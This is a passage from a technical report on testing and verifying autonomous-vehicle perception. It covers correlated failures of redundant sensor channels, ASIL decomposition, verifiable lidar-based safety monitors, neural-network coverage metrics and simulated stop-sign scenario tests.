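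Even if a vehicle detected all pedestrians equally well, it might not treat them equally. Human drivers have known racial and gender biases when deciding whether to yield to pedestrians. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tests language models and vision-language models on this decision and finds that they can inherit those biases. A pedestrian's race and gender therefore have to be irrelevant to the final decision as well as to detection.

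### When context should matter

A detector should clearly ignore a pedestrian's skin tone, but it is less obvious that it should ignore the surrounding scene. *Context in object detection* (2025), a review, describes how surroundings help identify a partly hidden object and narrow down where to search.

Context can change the answer considerably when the visual evidence is weak, but it hardly matters when the evidence is strong. Suppose that a person is present in 2% of image patches at a crossing and 0.2% of patches elsewhere. An image shows what looks like a head and shoulder above a parked van, and this view is 50 times as likely if a person is there as if not. Multiplying the prior odds by 50 gives a probability of about 51% at the crossing and 9% elsewhere. If the whole body is visible and the evidence is 100,000 times as likely with a person there, the probabilities are 99.95% and 99.5%.

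Full independence from context would therefore throw away useful information about people who are hard to see. But it is dangerous for a network to need context even when the object is in plain view. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) tested for this by editing objects out of street images and checking how a research network labelled the rest. Removing cars significantly affected the labelling of the road in 21% of cases and of the pavement in 22%, although both were still visible. The network had partly learned to tell road from pavement by where the cars were, which could fail on a street without cars.

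A verifier could therefore set a weaker requirement than independence: clear evidence of a pedestrian must be enough in any setting, but context may decide doubtful cases. Similarly, a red light alone must be enough to make the car stop, and so must a stationary car ahead. Testing this requires cases from the two rare cells of the table, where only one of these reasons is present. Even if a corrected model stopped at all 50 red lights with a clear road, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 6% on its failure rate there, so the tester would need many more such approaches than ordinary driving provides.

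## Whether separate perception channels fail independently

Features can be entangled inside one network, so designers often add a second perception channel, such as a lidar with its own detection software to supplement a camera. At night, a pedestrian in dark clothing may be nearly invisible to the camera but still reflect the lidar's laser pulses. Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues (2020), in *On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems*, argue that highly automated cars can meet their perception safety requirements only with redundant sensor hardware, although the amount needed is hard to specify.

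A second channel could also greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. To show directly that a system misses no more than one pedestrian in a million, a tester needs about three million independent trials without a miss, by the rule of three. If two channels fail independently, the tester only has to show that each misses no more than one in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 trials per channel. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated...*, made the same calculation for fatal perception errors. Their most favourable estimate for direct testing was 1.5 trillion labelled camera frames, which two independent channels would reduce to about 52 million.

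### Splitting a strict requirement

ISO 26262 has formal rules for counting redundancy toward a safety requirement. The standard grades safety requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. Below A, a company's ordinary quality management (QM) is enough. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2011), the part of the first edition that covers splitting requirements, allows a developer to replace one level D requirement with two, at levels B and B, C and A, or D and QM.

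Each of the two elements must satisfy the original requirement by itself. If the requirement is to detect a pedestrian in the car's path, the camera and lidar channels must each be able to do so alone. The elements must also be "sufficiently independent". If they are not, both keep the original level D. Two copies of the same software generally do not qualify, because they share any design faults.

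The current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), still has clauses on splitting requirements and on dependent failures, and it adds a framework for identifying dependent failures. It covers malfunctions, but not nominal performance. A network that runs as built but misses a pedestrian has not malfunctioned in the usual sense. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) therefore proposes extending the analysis of dependent failures to performance shortcomings, in chains from camera, radar and lidar to the decision software.

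### How correlation changes the joint miss rate

Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that two channels miss a pedestrian, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The product p₁p₂ is the joint miss rate under independence, and the other term is the addition due to correlation. For channels that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, the results are:

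| Correlation ρ | Both channels miss | Chance that the lidar misses a pedestrian the camera has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 1 in 500,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 1 in 1,700 | 60% |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 100% |

Here a correlation of 0.1, which would count as weak in most fields, makes joint misses about 100 times as common as independence predicts. The designer gets most of the benefit only if the correlation is about as small as the miss rate. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises Gottschalk and colleagues' estimate from 52 million frames to about 37 billion.

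### Why separately built channels fail together

Channels can have correlated misses even if they share no parts and their developers never communicate. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why for conventional programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. They imagined a large population of programmers who all write to the same specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of their programs that fail on x, so difficult inputs have a high θ(x).

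Now pick two programs at random. On a given input x, they fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the average failure rate, and its square is the joint failure rate under independence. The variance of θ is the amount by which the actual joint rate exceeds that figure, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together 26% of the time, which is more than the 25% expected under independence.

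Suppose that one driving scene in 100 is hard, and that each channel misses the pedestrian in a tenth of the hard scenes and never in the others. Each channel's overall miss rate is then 1 in 1,000. In a hard scene, both miss with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so both miss in 1 of every 10,000 scenes overall. This is almost the same rate as for a correlation of 0.1, even though the channels do not affect each other, fail independently within the hard scenes, and may have no bug in common.

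The error from assuming independence can be large when a system has many versions. Eckhardt and Lee made up a plausible distribution in which about 99% of inputs caused no failures and the average failure rate was 1 in 5,000. With majority voting, the system would need five versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but 17 with the assumed differences in difficulty between inputs.

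This suggests building channels whose hard scenes differ. A later paper, *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extends the model to programs developed by deliberately different methods and shows that this makes simultaneous failure less likely. The extended model replaces the variance with the covariance of the two difficulty functions. Suppose 1 scene in 100 is hard for the camera, 1 in 100 is hard for the lidar, and each misses a tenth of its hard scenes. If a tenth of the camera's hard scenes are also hard for the lidar, both miss in 1 scene in 100,000. That rate falls to 1 in 1,000,000 if the hard scenes overlap only by chance, and to zero if they never overlap.

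### Twenty-seven programs for one task

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, describes a 1984 test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, worked separately to write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment began.

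Knight and Leveson then ran each program on the same million test cases and compared its output with that of a heavily tested reference program. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently at their individual rates. Eight failed together on two of those cases.

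Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Programs with the same mistake did not always fail on the same cases. The cosine fault caused each affected program to fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made several fail together on only eight cases.

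The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that redundant programs may be less reliable than a calculation assuming independent failures predicts, not that they are useless.

### Networks trained for the same task

Trained networks can have difficulty with the same examples, much as programmers can share misconceptions. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small research networks to recognise handwritten letters or to sort small photographs into ten classes. They varied whether the two networks shared training data, architecture and the rule for choosing starting weights. The table gives the correlation between the networks' errors, averaged over ten runs.

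| What the two networks shared | Letters | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Data, architecture and starting rule | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Data only | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Architecture and starting rule only | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| None of these | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Changing the architecture made almost no difference. Separate training data helped, but both halves came from the same collection, so an ambiguous letter was probably hard for both networks. The letter networks that shared nothing were each wrong about 10.4% of the time. Both were wrong on about 6.5% of the letters by the joint formula, compared with 1.1% if their errors had been independent.

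The team also tried to remove the effect of difficulty. They sorted the images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the networks were and measured the correlation within each group. For networks that shared nothing, the correlation fell to about 0.25 in the group where they were most uncertain but was close to 1 where they were most confident. Wrong labels might explain part of this, because two networks that both give the right answer count as wrong if the label is wrong.

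Training the networks to avoid each other's errors helped only a little. A strong penalty on shared errors reduced the correlation for letters to below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty left the correlation at about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. A low correlation alone is therefore of little value, because a developer can get one by making a channel less accurate.

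Errors were less correlated when the networks saw different views of the object. Five networks that each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle had an average error correlation of about 0.24, compared with 0.67 for five networks that saw identical images of letters. All five networks in the digit test were still wrong at the same time on about 3% of the digits, whereas their individual error rates imply about 0.1% if their errors were independent. These were toy sensors, and Gottschalk and colleagues caution that the figures do not carry over directly to cameras, radar and lidar, which differ much more in their physics.

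Measuring the correlation ρ for the actual sensors to show that it is small enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. The uncertainty in a measured correlation near zero is roughly 1/√n for n independent trials, so a developer needs a few million trials to show that ρ is no larger than 0.001. Three million trials of the whole system would establish a joint miss rate of one in a million without any argument about independence.

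### Camera, radar and lidar

Cameras, radar and lidar have different weaknesses, so their failures probably overlap less than those of two camera networks. Darkness impairs a camera but hardly affects a lidar, which supplies its own light. But a parked van can hide a child from both, and heavy rain can degrade both. Channels can also share a power supply, a clock, a calibration error or a set of training labels. If annotators overlooked people in wheelchairs, camera and lidar networks trained on their labels may both learn to overlook them.

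Measuring these dependencies on the road takes a lot of work because someone has to establish what was really there. Berk (2018) calls the infeasible amount of testing required the "approval trap" and proposes using the redundancy between sensors to estimate each sensor's error rate. If the lidar reports a pedestrian and the camera does not, at least one of them is wrong, and a large fleet can record many such disagreements without human labels.

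*Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* (Kryda, Berk and colleagues, 2021) tests a statistical method of this kind on real data from five sensors with an overlapping field of view. It compares the method's estimates with a reference built from high-resolution lidar and human labels. The estimated reliabilities were of the right order of magnitude but did not match the reference exactly.

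Estimating a sensor's miss rate from its disagreements with another sensor may be good enough for judging that sensor alone, but not for calculating how often the two fail together. Suppose a fleet passes a million pedestrians, and the camera and the lidar each miss 1,000 of them, including 100 that both miss and neither records. The lidar detects 999,000 people, and the camera misses 900 of those. Dividing 900 by 999,000 gives an estimated miss rate for the camera of 0.09%, close to the true 0.1%, and the lidar's estimate is the same. Multiplying the two estimates predicts that both sensors will miss about one pedestrian in the million, but they actually miss 100.

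A method that works without labels must therefore model the dependence or check it against some other source. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors Considering Dependent Failures* shows how to plan tests that allow for both environmental conditions and dependent errors. Separating the results by condition exposes some of the differences in difficulty that cause joint misses. For example, if both channels do much worse in rain, a separate rate for rain shows the problem that their combined rate over all weather would hide.

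### One network that combines the sensors

A vehicle with two sensors may still have only one perception channel. Many designs use a single network, called a fusion model, that takes in camera images and lidar points together and produces one list of objects. Gottschalk and colleagues point out that such a design can be tested only as a whole, because no part of it detects objects on its own. If the network mishandles an unusual pedestrian, the second sensor may not help.

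A tester can measure how much a fusion model depends on each sensor by blanking the camera or the lidar, counting the misses, and comparing the result with a network trained on the remaining sensor alone. Suppose the fusion model finds 95% of pedestrians with both sensors and 40% without the lidar, while a camera-only network finds 80%. The images contain enough information to find most of the pedestrians, but the fusion model has learned to rely on the lidar. Developers can counter this reliance by hiding one sensor at random during training.

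Some end-to-end research models make little use of some of their sensors. Li and colleagues found this with VAD's cameras, and Motzkus and Bernhard found it with iPad's rear camera. A safety argument based on the number of sensors installed would overstate both models' redundancy.

A blanked sensor is also the easiest failure for a car to detect. A dirty lens, a frozen image or a lidar that has shifted slightly in its mount can supply plausible but wrong data, and the network has to resolve the conflict between sensors. A separate channel can at least raise an alarm in these cases. The designer then has to choose how to combine the channels. If either channel can trigger braking, the car misses fewer pedestrians but brakes for the false alarms of both. If both must agree, the car brakes for fewer false alarms but fails to brake for a pedestrian that either channel misses.

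### A simple detector beside the learned one

Another approach is to make the second channel simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. Under ISO's 2011 rules, when one element performs the main function and the other is a safety mechanism, the mechanism should carry the higher integrity level. A simple detector could then meet the level D requirement while the learned network needs only QM. The safety argument would depend mainly on what the detector can do, but the developer would still have to show that a fault in the network cannot disable the detector.

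Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, analysed a candidate that uses no machine learning. They reasoned that a car does not need to know what an obstacle is to avoid hitting it. It needs only the distance and the line on the road that it must not cross. Their detector, an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering, works on the vertical column of points that a lidar measures in each direction:

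1. Start with the lowest point, which the algorithm assumes is on the ground.
2. Calculate the slope between each point and the next one up.
3. If the slope changes by more than a threshold, such as 10 degrees, mark the point as part of an obstacle.

The slope between two points is close to zero on flat ground and 90 degrees on an upright surface, so two beams that land on an upright obstacle must trigger the detector. If neighbouring beams are 0.3 degrees apart, they are about 21 centimetres apart vertically at a distance of 40 metres. The lowest beam to clear the ground then hits an obstacle at that distance at most 21 centimetres up, and the next beam hits it at most 42 centimetres up. The detector must therefore find any upright obstacle at 40 metres that is taller than 42 centimetres.

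Bansal and colleagues proved similar bounds for sloping surfaces, raised obstacles and hills, and bounded the effect of measurement noise. For the lidar in Waymo's public dataset, the minimum heights they plotted for guaranteed detection were below half a metre at distances up to 75 metres. A standing child is taller than that, but a person lying in the road could be too low for guaranteed detection at long range.

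Bansal and colleagues then tested the detector on recordings of 16 clear-weather scenes from that dataset. Of 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 posed a risk of collision and were far enough away for the method to apply. An automatic check passed 7,402 of these. They inspected the other 163 by hand and judged that the detector had missed none of them. In 153 cases the labelled box was larger than the real object or misplaced, and in ten the detector had split one vehicle into several pieces.

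This result is encouraging, but the number of independent trials is much smaller than 7,565 because the same objects appear in successive frames. All ten split detections were of one vehicle. The test also counted only misses, so it does not show how often the detector would make a car brake unnecessarily.

The proof applies only when the laser pulses return normally. It excludes rain, fog, dust and smoke, as well as very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces. The main lidar also cannot cover the first 6.7 metres around the car, and at 75 metres an obstacle must be about 17 centimetres wide to guarantee that a beam hits it.

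Jackson and colleagues doubt that such a simple detector can be enough. They want a safety monitor to be verifiable, to intervene only when necessary and to catch real dangers in a wide range of conditions. Snow makes these aims conflict. A monitor that treats every nearby reflection as an obstacle will brake for snowflakes. One that ignores scattered reflections may miss a motorcycle, and one that can tell snowflakes from a motorcycle may be too complex to verify.

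In an alternative design called Certified Control, the main system must give the monitor evidence that the road ahead is clear. The main system can use any software to filter out the snow. It then selects lidar points beyond the car's stopping distance and sends them to the monitor. The sensor digitally signs the points so that the main system cannot invent any. The monitor checks that every point is far enough away, that the points span the whole lane and that the gaps between them are small. An obstacle wider and taller than the largest gaps would have blocked some of the beams. If the learned software overlooks a rock, it still cannot supply points from the road behind the rock, so the monitor rejects the evidence and stops the car.

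The monitor took 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries. Jackson and colleagues proved the monitor correct by hand, then tested it on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti standing in for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The monitor let the car continue through the confetti, and it stopped the car when they deliberately made the controller filter out the cables.

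Certified Control can miss a tall, thin object that fits between the lidar points, and it cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. A bug in the main system can also stop the car on an empty road, because the monitor brakes when it doesn't receive evidence that the road is clear. On a motorway, that could cause a rear-end collision.

Both designs remove the learned network from the part of the system that must be trusted to detect a solid obstacle, but they still depend on the lidar. If the main perception component uses the same lidar, a faulty sensor can affect both channels. A check for free space would not stop a car from running a red light at an empty junction. Jackson and colleagues designed further checks for lane markings but had not verified their code. A camera-based check is harder to keep simple because finding the markings usually takes a neural network.

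## Using hidden features to judge a test set

A test set of 10,000 street images can still leave out a situation that the detector handles badly, and a tester can't tell this from the set's size. The tester needs a list of what the images should cover and a count of how many items they do cover. The list can include neurons or hidden features in the network that the images should exercise, or road conditions such as fog, distance and occlusion (one object partly hiding another).

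### Counting activated neurons

Almost any image runs all of a network's code, so researchers looked for a finer measure than code coverage. Neuron coverage is the percentage of neurons whose activation rises above a threshold, such as zero, for at least one image in the test set. If a neuron's activation never does, the network may have learned some behaviour that the tests did not trigger. *Weight-based Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks*, by Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues, traces the measure to DeepXplore, a 2017 tool by Pei and colleagues that generates inputs on which several networks disagree. DeepTest later built on this work to test driving networks.

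In the two-neuron layer described earlier, a test set can reach full neuron coverage without including every feature. An image with a red light and a pedestrian gives activations of 0.5 and 0.87, which activates both neurons, so coverage reaches 100% after a single test, even though that test includes no traffic cone. A cone alone gives −0.5 and −0.87, which activates neither neuron, so a thousand such images would leave coverage at zero.

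Coverage can also rise too easily in a large network. Suppose each neuron has a 10% chance of being active on any ordinary daytime road image, independently of the other images. After 100 such images, the chance that a given neuron has been active at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 99.997%, even if none of the images shows a pedestrian.

Later measures also track how strongly neurons activate or how neurons in successive layers are connected, but Alshareef and colleagues cite evidence that these refinements do not solve the problem. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of natural images in it that the network misclassified. Another 2019 study found only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness. Neuron coverage is a poor guide to how often or where a detector is wrong, which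 is what a certifier wants to know.

### From neurons to hidden features

A group at the University of Liverpool proposed counting hidden features instead. Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021), in *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation*, argue that single neurons have no clear meaning, whereas features are what training actually shapes. Their method summarises a neural network as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect variables and each variable has a table of probabilities. It has four steps:

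1. Choose a few layers. Later experiments used three, two of them just after blocks of convolutions and one near the output.
2. Extract a few hidden features from each layer. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the directions along which the activations vary most over the training images. Each image then has one value for each feature.
3. Divide each feature's values into intervals, such as five of equal width or five that each contain a fifth of the training images. The tester can add an empty interval at each end for values outside the training range.
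4. Fit the Bayesian network, with an arrow from every feature in one chosen layer to every feature in the next. For a feature in the first chosen layer, the table gives the proportion of images in each interval. For a later feature, it gives those proportions separately for each combination of intervals in the layer before.

The number of features has to stay small because the tables grow exponentially. Three features with five intervals each make 125 combinations, and each additional feature multiplies that number by five.

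Principal component analysis favours features that account for a lot of variance, so, like a sparse autoencoder, it can easily miss a rare feature that matters for safety, such as one that represents wheelchair users. Later steps cannot recover the features it misses.

To score a test set, the tester runs its images through the network and finds which interval each feature value falls into. An interval counts as covered if at least a small proportion ε of the images have values in it. Feature coverage is the share of intervals covered, averaged over the features. A second score measures coverage of combinations of intervals in neighbouring layers. In a small example by Berthier and colleagues, a test set covers every interval but only 94% of the combinations.

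The DeepConcolic tool can then look for the missing tests. It picks an uncovered interval, takes an existing image whose feature value is close to it, and solves for the smallest pixel change that should move the value into the interval. If the new image is close to the original but the network labels it differently, it is an adversarial example. Most of the adversarial examples in the 2021 experiments came from versions with the empty end intervals. Those intervals are useful for finding odd behaviour, but covering them requires inputs unlike the training data, and perhaps unlike anything on a road.

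### Turning a shift into a weight

Plain feature coverage treats all features as equally important. To change that, Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Latent Features in Neural Networks*, proposed in 2022 to weight each feature by how sensitive the Bayesian network is to it:

1. For each training image, calculate the probability that the Bayesian network assigns to its combination of intervals.
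2. Shift one feature by moving every image to a neighbouring interval of that feature, chosen at random if there are two. Leave the other features as they were.
3. Calculate the probabilities again and measure the distance between the old list and the new one.
4. Repeat this for every feature, and convert the distances d into weights with the softmax function, w = e^d / Σe^d, so that they add up to 1.

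The 2023 paper then uses such weights to score a test set:

weighted coverage = Σ (weight of the feature × share of its intervals covered).

The distance depends on how closely a feature is associated with its neighbours and on how evenly the images fill its intervals. For example, suppose feature A is low in half the images, and a later feature B is low in 90% of the images where A is low and 10% of those where A is high. An image with both low has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and shifting A to high reduces this to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If B were unrelated to A, the shift would not change the probability.

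Importance in this sense is different from importance to a decision. Suppose a feature in the last chosen layer has equally full intervals and is unrelated to the features before it. Shifting it leaves every probability unchanged, so its distance is zero, even if the remaining layers use it to decide whether to brake. Alshareef and colleagues acknowledge that their abstraction does not relate hidden features to the network's decisions, but they also describe the importance values as indicating a feature's role in the decision process.

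Their worked example has six features, two from each of three layers in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They give ten different distances for each feature. The table shows two of these distances and the weights calculated from them. The label (2, 1) means feature 1 of layer 2, with features numbered from zero. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists.

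| Hidden feature | Correlation distance | Softmax weight | L1 distance | Softmax weight | L1 distance as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.142 | 0.141 | 150 | almost 0 | 0.085 |
| (1, 1) | 0.448 | 0.192 | 340 | almost 0 | 0.193 |
| (2, 0) | 0.332 | 0.171 | 325 | almost 0 | 0.184 |
| (2, 1) | 0.395 | 0.182 | 360 | almost 1 | 0.204 |
| (3, 0) | 0.170 | 0.145 | 276 | almost 0 | 0.156 |
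| (3, 1) | 0.318 | 0.169 | 315 | almost 0 | 0.178 |

The 2022 example uses the correlation distance, which gives weights between 0.141 and 0.192. Equal weights would each be 0.167, so the weighting hardly changes the coverage score. The L1 distance instead gives feature (2, 1) practically all the weight.

This happens because softmax weights depend on the absolute differences between distances. The largest correlation distance exceeds the smallest by 0.306, so the feature with the largest gets e^0.306, or 1.36, times the weight of the feature with the smallest. The two largest L1 distances differ by 20, so one feature gets about 485 million times the weight of the other. Mean absolute error, another of the ten distances, contains the same information as the L1 distance, because it is the L1 distance divided by the number of probabilities compared, here about 600,000. But its values are so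 small that softmax gives every feature a weight of 0.167.

A test set that covers all five intervals of feature (2, 1) but only one interval of every other feature would have a weighted coverage of almost 100% with the L1 distance, 35% with the correlation distance and 33% with mean absolute error. A developer who could choose the distance after seeing the results could report any of these figures.

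The later work avoids the worst of this by dividing each distance by the total, as in the last column of the table, so the unit no longer matters. The doctoral thesis *A Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks Using Bayesian Network Abstraction* (Alshareef, 2023) gives the new formula, but its worked example still shows the softmax weights. With the new formula, the correlation weights would range from 0.079 to 0.248.

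The choice of distance still affects which feature ranks first. In the thesis's larger example, which has nine features from another digit network, the L1, correlation and Jensen–Shannon distances each rank a different feature first. The L1 weights in that example are again close to equal, ranging from 0.099 to 0.117.

### Zeros in the pairwise matrix

To measure how features affect one another, Alshareef and colleagues also shifted one feature in the recorded data, refitted all the probability tables, and calculated the mean squared change in each table. With six features and six tables, the full matrix has 36 entries, which the table below groups by layer.

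| Feature shifted | Change in its own table | Changes in the two tables of the next layer | Change in every other table |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.0030 | 0.0086 and 0.0081 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.0026 | 0.0078 and 0.0087 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0.0143 | 0.0113 and 0.0081 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 0.0102 | 0.0089 and 0.0114 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | 0.0229 | no later layer | 0 |
| (3, 1) | 0.0161 | no later layer | 0 |

The last column represents 22 zeros in the full matrix. The method guarantees these zeros, so they are not evidence of independence. The table for (3, 0) contains only (3, 0) and the two layer-2 features that point to it. Shifting (1, 0) in the records does not change any of those three columns, so refitting must produce the same table. For the same reason, features in one layer can never appear to affect each other.

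Suppose, as an extreme case, that a network copies one feature from layer to layer, so that A, B and C are always all low or all high. Swapping low and high in the records for A completely reverses the table for B given A. The table for C given B does not involve A, so it stays the same and the matrix shows a zero, even though A entirely determines C in the network.

The 2022 paper calls the zeros between layers 1 and 3 surprising. Alshareef later attributes them to the structure of the original network, in which each layer receives its input only from the one before. But a change in layer 1 of such a network still reaches layer 3 through layer 2. Testing for functional independence would require intervening inside the neural network.

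The nonzero entries are more informative. An entry larger than sampling noise would produce indicates that the later feature is associated with the earlier one, because otherwise shifting the earlier feature would not change the later one's table. But the association can come from the images as well as from the network's own calculations.

### What the coverage experiments measured

The Liverpool experiments described here all used small image classifiers and no driving data. The 2022 networks had about 312,000 and 890,000 trainable weights. One classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with 99.38% accuracy, and the other sorted the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes with 81% accuracy. Alshareef leaves a case study on self-driving cars to future work.

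In the thesis, Alshareef tried to link the features to decisions by adding a node for the predicted label, so that the Bayesian network could act as a classifier. She then shifted each feature and counted how many predictions changed. For the digit network, the weights for six features ran from 0.067 to 0.247, a much wider spread than before. But the predictions came from the Bayesian network, which was less accurate than the original network. These weights came from a design that connected the label node to every feature, and the best accuracy with that design was 93% on the digits and 63% on CIFAR-10. A feature could therefore matter more or less to the Bayesian network than to the original. Connecting the label node only to the deepest features brought the accuracies closer, to 97.7% compared with 97.8% for a smaller digit network. But in a design of that kind, shifting any other feature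 changed no predictions, which again followed from the structure of the diagram.

The 2023 experiments used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, to test whether weights help DeepConcolic raise coverage. Each run started with 10 or 100 images and made up to 100 attempts to add more. Without weights, 254 of 256 runs failed to reach full coverage. Final coverage was generally higher with weights.

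Weighted and unweighted coverage are different scores, so a higher figure on one than on the other does not mean a better test set. In the one pair of runs the paper reports in detail, covering two new intervals raised unweighted coverage from 81.0% to 84.1%, and covering three raised weighted coverage from 84.1% to 89.6%. With equal weights, three intervals would have added 4.8 percentage points, so the weights account for less than one point of the weighted gain. The experiments also do not test whether sets with higher coverage reveal more errors on natural images, a test that neuron coverage failed.

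The Bayesian network may be more useful for detecting unusual data. Berthier and colleagues suggest flagging any input whose combination of intervals has zero probability, and refitting the network's probability tables on data collected during operation to see whether conditions have changed. In the 2022 experiments, the probabilities for 10,000 test images differed noticeably from those for adversarially altered copies under most attacks, though some versions of the method did not detect the Carlini–Wagner attack. A test set whose probabilities differ greatly from those of recent road images would represent the road poorly, even if its coverage were high.

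### Attributes that people can name

A tester cannot easily collect more images for a hidden-feature interval, such as the fourth interval of feature (2, 1). But attributes such as occlusion, distance and fog describe the scene itself, so a tester can request more images of them or create them in a simulator. An assessor can also compare them with the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the developer designed the system.

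The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* describes work of this kind at Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute. The researchers modified CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to record the attributes of every scene, and trained a research network called DeepLabv3+ to label each pixel. They then moved a pedestrian around one scene, keeping everything else the same. The network did better when the pedestrian was nearby, as expected, but its performance also differed between left and right positions, so distance was not the only factor. According to the article, a poor score for one attribute may come from an interaction between several, such as location, contrast and occlusion.

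Testing every combination soon becomes impossible. Ten attributes with five values each make 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. An easier goal is to include every pair of values at least once, such as heavy fog with a distant pedestrian, and heavy fog with a half-hidden one. Any two attributes have 25 pairs of values, and each test contains only one of them, so this takes at least 25 tests.

For ten attributes, the true minimum is somewhat higher than 25. In a set of exactly 25 tests, every pair of values would appear only once, so no two tests could share more than one value. Each test would also share its value of each attribute with four others. With ten attributes, those would have to be 40 different tests, but only 24 others exist. A set that covers every pair would still be tiny compared with the 9.8 million possible combinations.

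A test set that covers every pair of values can still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians only when it is night, it is raining and a van half hides the person. Three attributes with five values each have 125 combinations, so covering them all takes at least 125 tests. A set of 50 tests must leave out at least 75 combinations, quite possibly including the one that causes the failure.

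They are also not enough when the detector fails only some of the time. If it misses 10% of pedestrians in rain at night, a single test of that pair will pass nine times out of ten. Estimating the failure rate takes many independent trials. Each test also contains 45 pairs of values, so when a test fails, finding the pair responsible takes further tests that change one attribute at a time.

Testing more combinations of the listed attributes can't make up for an attribute missing from the list. Hidden features could help find missing attributes. A tester could find an interval of a hidden feature's values that contains many training images but no test images, then check whether those training images have something in common. If they all showed wet roads reflecting headlights, reflections would belong on the list.

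### One stop sign in 2,028 scenarios

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, tested every combination of a short list of conditions. In the CARLA simulator, a car approached a single stop sign at a constant 30 miles per hour. The team used five research detectors trained on general photographs (YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR). None of the results concerns a vehicle in service.

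The pass rule came from a formula for stopping distance in metres:

sr/3.6 + s²/(250f),

where s is the speed in kilometres per hour, r is the reaction time in seconds and f is the friction of the road. With a one-second reaction on dry asphalt (f = 0.75), the car needs about 25.8 metres. The team set the limit at 25.55 metres. To pass, the average confidence of the five detectors had to reach 0.75 before that point and stay there. Any detector with a confidence below 0.20 counted as zero.

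Under this rule, a single missed detection can fail a scenario. If four detectors report the sign with a confidence of 0.9 and the fifth misses it, the average is 0.72, which is too low to pass. The rule is more lenient in rain, because the team kept the dry-road limit even though the same formula with f = 0.25 gives 50.7 metres. A rainy scenario could therefore pass even though the detectors recognised the sign too late for a wet road.

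The first set of experiments combined three values each for cloud, rain, fog, the sun's height and its compass direction with four levels of occlusion, making 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. The second set had 1,056 scenarios, with more extreme weather and more kinds of obstruction, including trees, graffiti and altered signs. Of the weather conditions, fog and the sun's height had the largest effects, and the detectors disagreed most in dense fog at night.

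Many scenarios passed, including the baseline with clear weather and an unobstructed sign. The team described eight bad cases in detail, six of which are in the table. They chose these cases to illustrate poor performance, so the cases do not show how common failure was.

| Conditions | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it reached 0.75 for good |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, ambulance partly hiding the sign | about 0 | 13.5 m |
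| Rainy night, same ambulance | about 0 | 12.5 m |
| Cloud, rain and fog at night, same ambulance | about 0 | 11–12 m |
| Clear day, altered sign | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Altered sign, dense fog, low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |
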